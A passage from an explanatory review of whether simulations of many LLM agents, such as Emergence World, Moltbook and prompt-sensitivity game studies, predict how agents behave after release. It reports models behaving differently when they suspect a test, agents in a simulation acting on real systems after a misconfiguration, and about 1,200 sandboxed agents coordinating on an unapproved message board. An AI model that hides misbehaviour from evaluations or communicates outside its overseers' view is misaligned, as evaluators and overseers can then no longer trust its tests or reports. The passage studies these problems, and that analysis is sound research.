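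The same doubt applies to the most dramatic event in Emergence World. Mira, one of the two agents that started most of the mixed town's fires, cast the deciding vote for its own deletion and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The vote had consequences inside the simulation, but the diary is weak evidence about why Mira cast it, because a character in a novel might write the same sentence.

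### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook soon claimed about 1.5 million agents. In early February 2026 the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone and listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. One person could register huge numbers of accounts with a short program, so the 1.5 million figure counted registrations, not active agents. The site also had no way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post, and for a time outsiders could change other users' posts through the open database.

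In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes up at regular intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post breaks the rhythm. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts, divided by the average gap. Suppose two agents each average four hours between posts:

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Standard deviation | Divided by the average |
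|---|---|---|
| **4, 4, 4, 4** | 0 | 0 |
| **1, 1, 1, 13** | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The first agent appears autonomous, while the second appears to have been operated by a person for part of the day. Li traced six of the episodes that made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

Timing is only an indirect clue to whether an agent acted by itself. An owner may have told the agent to post without telling it what to say, and a person could write posts in advance and release them every four hours. Even so, anyone who cites a striking post as evidence of what agents do by themselves would first need to show that nobody prompted it.

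### Whether the agents influenced one another

A society needs members who respond to each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou compared what Moltbook's agents wrote over time. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents stayed different from one another. They hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with, and no lasting leaders emerged.

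The two settings give agents very different reasons to respond to each other, which may explain why this seems to contradict Akkil's account of hugs and crimes spreading from agent to agent. In Emergence World, a neighbour can burn down an agent's home, and the agent's prompt includes reminders of who its enemies are. On Moltbook, an agent reads some posts by strangers, writes a few of its own and leaves. It loses nothing by ignoring the strangers. Similarly, Hsing and colleagues found that seeded cooperators persuaded teammates in a shared debate far more easily than they persuaded strangers in private trades.

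The studies also differ in that Ming Li and colleagues looked at the content of posts, while Akkil was talking about actions. An agent might keep posting in its usual style and still run code that another agent recommended. Influence on actions matters more for security.

Owners' instructions complicate both questions. An OpenClaw agent's character comes largely from a text file that its owner can edit, so two agents on the same model can behave quite differently. Such text can have a very large effect. In Rehm's fishery, a short note on the ballot determined whether nearly all the agents or hardly any voted for their own removal. If many Moltbook agents take up a new topic on the same day, they may have influenced one another, or their owners may have read the same news story and changed their instructions.

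### Finding causes in a town and on a network

In Emergence World, researchers can give ten agents the same starting conditions and change only the model. They can also stage a fire or replay a day. When the towns turn out differently, the model is a plausible cause if the difference recurs across repeated runs. But the researchers also invented the requirements for staying alive, the punishment for theft and the characters' jobs. Nobody outside the simulation lives under these rules, and different choices might have produced a peaceful Gemini town or a violent Claude one.

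Moltbook's agents had human owners, who gave them access to real email accounts and files, so a stolen password was a real loss. People could observe such a network directly instead of guessing what it would look like. But the agents differ in their model, their instructions and how involved their owners are, and outsiders can't reliably see any of these. A study of Moltbook can therefore show that agents posted something harmful more easily than it can explain why.

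An operator could combine some of the advantages of both, for example by hiding a random half of the posts from each agent and checking whether agents that had seen a post behaved differently from those that hadn't. Owners' instructions and the day's news would be about the same in both groups, so any difference would be due to the post. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't decide what the agents see, but Meta, which bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, could.

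## When simulated behaviour is evidence about deployed behaviour

Meta could experiment on Moltbook because the network already exists. A developer that wants to predict how a population of agents will behave after release has to rely on a simulation, and needs a reason to believe the result will hold outside it.

### The case for large simulations

The effect of a new kind of agent on society depends partly on the agent itself and partly on what happens when many of them interact. Researchers can't try out several sets of rules on a whole economy, but in a simulation they can start the same population a hundred times and change one rule in half of the runs. They could find out whether binding promises still help when agents often make mistakes, or whether a trait that helps when every agent has it also helps when only one in ten does.

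Armed forces have used war games for more than a century, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks. Simulations of AI agents have an advantage over both, because the agent in the simulation can be the same model a company plans to release. They may also reveal effects that nobody would have thought to put into an equation.

Even with a large computing budget, simulation can cover only a tiny share of the possible starting conditions, and a run lasts hours or weeks, while deployment lasts years. Realism also conflicts with safety, because giving agents real internet access makes conditions more realistic but also lets their mistakes have real consequences.

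### Simple games and complicated ones

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that cooperation in today's experiments is weak evidence of cooperation in the real world because the usual games leave out too much. But failures in richer scenarios are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail through poor reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

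The contract experiments support her view. CoopEval's one-number contracts worked well, but ContractSim's more realistic catering deals sometimes left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal.

Simple games can still show whether a model responds to incentives. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models played a public goods game in which the pot grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. All three contributed more when the factor was higher, as theory predicts. More capable models make complicated scenarios easier to interpret, because confusion causes fewer of the failures, but they don't make a two-move game any more similar to a supply contract.

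### How wording changes the result

Tilli next objects that a change of wording can alter what agents do even when the game stays the same. She cites *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games. The games differ only in how a player ranks four results: both cooperate (R), both defect (P), the player alone defects (T), and the player alone cooperates (S).

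| Game | Ranking | Best move for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | T > R > P > S | Defect |
| **Snowdrift** | T > R > S > P | The opposite of the other player's move |
| **Stag hunt** | R > T > P > S | The same as the other player's move |
| **Prisoner's delight** | R > T > S > P | Cooperate |

Each game came in five settings, including a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives and a chat between friends. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times per model. In the chat between friends, GPT-4 always cooperated, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other settings, it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, and mostly defected in the other two games. For GPT-3.5, the setting mattered more than the game.

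GPT-4's behaviour may not be a mistake, because a setting can carry information that a sensible agent should use. Friends usually meet again, and GPT-4 gave the long-term relationship as a reason for cooperating, although the prompt had ruled this out. It's more worrying when a meaningless change has the same effect as a change of setting.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested such a change. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both had the same description of themselves, as strategic players who want to maximise their points, written either as a paragraph or as a bullet list. With GPT-5.2, the bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The size of the gap depended on the model:

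| Model | Gap between formats (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | about 77 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 76 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | about 36 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | about 1 |

The gap may be so large because cooperating and defecting are both defensible in a repeated game, so a small change can switch the model from one to the other. DeepSeek may ignore formatting, or it may play the same way regardless of the prompt. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game had less effect, usually moving cooperation by less than 10 points.

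Other recent experiments support this. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a move already filled in. How strongly this default influenced the models depended more on the wording of that line than on which model was used. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change which move is best, yet some models cooperated more as the stakes rose and others less. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, cooperation hardly changed with the payoffs or with how much the models reasoned, which is more reassuring. But it fell when the prompt told agents how "different" their partner was instead of how "similar", although the two scores contained the same information.

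Newer models therefore haven't removed this objection. A tester can partly answer it by running the simulation with many wordings of the same task and reporting the whole range of results. That would also be closer to deployment, where thousands of owners will each describe the task in their own way.

### Cooperation by mistake

An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it hasn't noticed that defecting would serve its goals better. Tilli worries that testers will take this for good character and feel safe. Testers could also mistake incompetence for spite. GPT-3.5 often defected in the prisoner's delight, where defecting lowers a player's own score whatever the other player does, but it may have done so because it miscalculated the payoffs.

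Newer models weaken the objection, at least in games with stated payoffs. The selfish agents in CoopEval and ContractSim could clearly identify when defecting would increase their payoffs. The problem remains in longer tasks, as the peaceful but short-lived GPT-5-mini town in Emergence World showed.

A reassuring result can also go out of date. If a model cooperated only because it missed an opportunity to gain by defecting, its successor may find that opportunity, so developers have to repeat the test with each new model.

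### Agents that recognise a test

Tilli's last objection concerns evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising tests, adds that a model may instead behave worse because it believes simulated actions have no consequences.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size, so this objection is likely to become stronger.

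*SayDo* (2026) gives an idea of how much the results might change. It tests whether models refuse dangerous tasks, both in a single answer and while controlling a simulated robot step by step. Where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the robot episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If it suspected a test 19% of the time, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be

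0.19 × 24% + 0.81 × 39% ≈ 36%.

The test would then understate the 39% rate by only about 3 points. But the true effect could be larger, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. It could also be smaller, if the most obvious dangers make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently because they think they are being tested. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Both findings can be true if models sometimes ignore a suspicion they have written down and sometimes act on one they haven't. In one SayDo episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might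 be correct, but still took the unsafe action.

Safety training can also make simulated behaviour harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at noticing tests.

### When a closed test isn't closed

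A model that mistakes reality for a simulation can do more damage than one that recognises a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported incidents in which it had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, and Claude acted on real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

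The incidents make it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation as play-acting, since a deployed agent could wrongly conclude that it is being simulated. But they don't show what Claude would have done if it had known the truth.

A different assumption, that agents meant to be kept apart would stay apart, failed at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board from separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments.

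This also affects how much evidence the runs provide. A tester normally treats separate runs as independent evidence, but by the formula given earlier for traders' errors in financial markets, 1,200 runs with a correlation of only 0.1 are about as informative as ten independent ones. Before relying on a large number of runs, a tester has to check that the agents couldn't communicate.

### Measuring agents' properties instead

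Tilli proposes to study the properties that make agents cooperate or not, instead of judging them by whole scenarios. Researchers would work out how a given property affects groups, and separately measure how much of it an agent has. Her list has 27 properties in five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| **Basic motives** | Altruism, spite, patience |
| **Understanding itself and others** | Predicting others, judging whom to trust |
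| **Communication and commitment** | Keeping promises, deception, threats |
| **Norms** | Recognising norms, punishing those who break them |
| **Strategy** | Pursuing goals consistently, resisting exploitation |

A tester can measure one property with many small tasks in different settings, so a quirk of one prompt matters less. Small tasks may also look less like a test than an invented town does. GovSim offers some support for this approach, since the catches that models chose on their own largely predicted how long their groups survived. But more capable models may have done better at both, so this doesn't prove that skill at choosing catches made the groups last longer.

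The wording problem also affects this proposal. If a bullet list can change how often GPT-5.2 cooperates by 76 points, it could also change a measurement of altruism. An agent's properties may also depend on which other agents it interacts with, as Tilli acknowledges and the mixed groups in the fishery suggest. The 27 properties form 351 pairs, and any pair might have effects that neither property has alone.

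Her plan still uses simulations. Researchers would measure the agents, predict how a group of them will behave, and then run the group to test the prediction. A failed prediction would show that a property was missing or badly defined. This is a stronger use of simulation than watching a group and explaining the result afterwards.

### How the world adapts after release

A good measurement of an agent can mislead if the people and systems around it change. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this is normal. They use "solipsistic" to describe a developer who treats the world as if it doesn't respond to the agent.

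In standard reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s takes action a, and a new situation s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities stay the same whatever strategy the agent learns. After release, the probabilities depend on the strategy, because people change their habits in response, institutions change their rules, and rival developers retrain their systems.

One of their examples is a city where AI assistants make false restaurant bookings. Suppose a restaurant has 100 seats and nobody turns up for a fifth of its bookings. In a simulation where restaurants never change how many bookings they accept, 20 seats stay empty. A real owner would start accepting 125 bookings to fill the room. If the assistants' developer then stops the false bookings, 125 people arrive for 100 seats, a problem the simulation would not have shown.

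Trivedi and colleagues therefore call for dynamic evaluation, in which the other parties adapt to the agent under test. Most of the experiments described so far do this only in part. Melting Pot's background agents react during a game but don't learn new ways to exploit a visitor, and CoopEval's simulation of how models spread never adds a new model. Parties also adapt at different speeds. Rival software may take days and a legislature years, so a two-week run can't cover both.

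Trivedi and colleagues argue against predicting how people will adapt to a system and simulating those responses. They say that past data can't contain responses to a system that has never existed, that people also react to the forecasts themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. These are good reasons not to expect a complete forecast, but weaker reasons not to simulate a few likely responses, such as restaurants overbooking. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that more capable agents will provoke sharper reactions, but they don't measure the gap between simulated and real behaviour for any deployed system.

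### Tracing a group result to local rules

When a simulation goes wrong, the developer needs to know which part to change. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose explaining each group result by the local interactions that produce it: who sees whose output, in what order, and what each agent remembers. Researchers would pick a risk, write down rules that might be enough to cause it, and simulate them to see whether the risk appears. They would then test remedies in the same simulation before comparing the results with data from deployed agents.

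Pierucci and colleagues studied herding in agents that browsed a feed of 48 news items and chose which to endorse. The researchers shuffled the items for every visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements.

An item's position affected the agents' choices far more than its number of endorsements. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items and ignored those near the bottom, even ones with many endorsements. Among the items at the top, those with any endorsements were more likely to be chosen, but having more made no consistent difference.

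This suggests giving each agent its own random order. When every agent sees the same ranking and chooses from the top four, only those four items get any attention. With random orders, each item would be in the top four for one visit in twelve on average. Hiding the endorsement counts would probably help much less.

The experiment doesn't complete the method because it doesn't compare the simulation with deployed agents. The mechanism may also depend on the task. In Magentic Marketplace, the order of search results hardly affected the leading models' choices. Even if a set of rules produces herding, a real network could herd for another reason.

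### How researchers validate a simulation

Researchers have several ways to check a simulation against the world, each with its own weakness:

| Check | What researchers do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibration** | Set the simulation's numbers from real data | A flexible model can fit almost any data |
| **Known patterns** | See whether a familiar result appears | Different causes can produce the same pattern |
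| **Unseen data** | Predict data that they didn't use to build it | Conditions may change after release |
| **Varied assumptions** | Repeat the runs with other prompts, models and settings | A stable result can still be wrong |

Calibration worked well on Interstate 24, where recorded drives supplied the traffic waves. Simulations of societies rarely have such data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour was believable. Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, which was also a problem with Emergence World's published results.

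Larooij and Törnberg apply a standard called operational validity, which requires a simulation to be accurate enough for its purpose. Researchers often simulate a social network to test a new ranking algorithm, then check whether the posts read like real ones. That check is irrelevant unless the algorithm responds to writing style. The researchers need to know when users react to one another and how the ranking changes this.

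Reproducing a known pattern is better evidence, but the size of the effect matters too. One reviewed study reproduced Reddit users' tendency to follow earlier likes and dislikes, though its agents followed the crowd more than people do. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of the pattern. A simulation is less likely to pass a test by accident if it has to predict unseen data. Another study gave simulated shoppers part of real customers' purchase histories and tested whether they would buy what those customers bought next.

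These reviews concern simulated people, while a developer may be testing the actual product. The product's agents don't need to resemble real people, but the simulated customers, owners and rivals around them do. Language models tend to play an "average persona", according to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025). A market of average customers would contain few of the odd requests and forgotten details that caused trouble in Project Deal.

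Ye and colleagues say the amount of checking should match the claim. A simulation that only suggests an idea needs little, one that claims to explain why something happens needs more, and one meant to guide policy needs the most. They also distinguish changes to the setup that should affect the result from changes that shouldn't. In their simulated social network of 100 agents, linking like-minded agents slightly more often at the start raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Initial links should matter, so this sensitivity only limits where the finding applies. If rewriting the prompt as a bullet list had done the same, the finding itself would be in doubt, because formatting shouldn't matter.

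No study can vary every design choice. Five choices with three options each make 243 combinations, and running each combination 30 times would take 7,290 runs. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most closely tied to the claim, and testing several models before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

### What an emergency team found useful

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of building simulations with a university's emergency-preparedness team. In the first, 100 agents spread rumours online during a lockdown. The team cared about the problem but rejected the simulation because they had no way to check it against real conversations.

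They chose the graduation ceremony instead, which happens every year and which the researchers could watch. In early versions, every agent walked at the same speed, and when the staff saw this they asked about people with disabilities. The researchers found a bigger omission when they watched the real ceremony in May 2025. Students went to find their families, and the worst crowding was near the family seats. The researchers added relatives and increased the number of agents to 13,000, the size of the real crowd. A language model made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while ordinary rules moved them around the stadium.

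The team then accepted that the simulation matched a normal departure, which takes about 20 minutes, and used it to explore emergencies. In a simulated storm, moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference, but opening an unused exit let 80% of the crowd leave in 23% less time. The university began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible, and the team adopted changes to the coordinators' training and to the procedures for different kinds of emergency.

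The staff wanted something they could compare with their own experience and use for decisions within their authority, and they didn't expect an exact forecast. They also found the simulation's early mistakes useful, because these reminded them of things they hadn't thought to mention in interviews.

Their confidence is limited evidence that the simulation is accurate. Li and colleagues rebuilt the simulation after watching the ceremony and then compared it with the same ceremony, so they didn't test its predictions on unseen data. Watching people leave calmly also provides little evidence of how they would behave during a bomb threat, and the researchers didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They could partly check the simulation by publishing the crowding it predicts at each exit before the next graduation, then counting the people who use each one.
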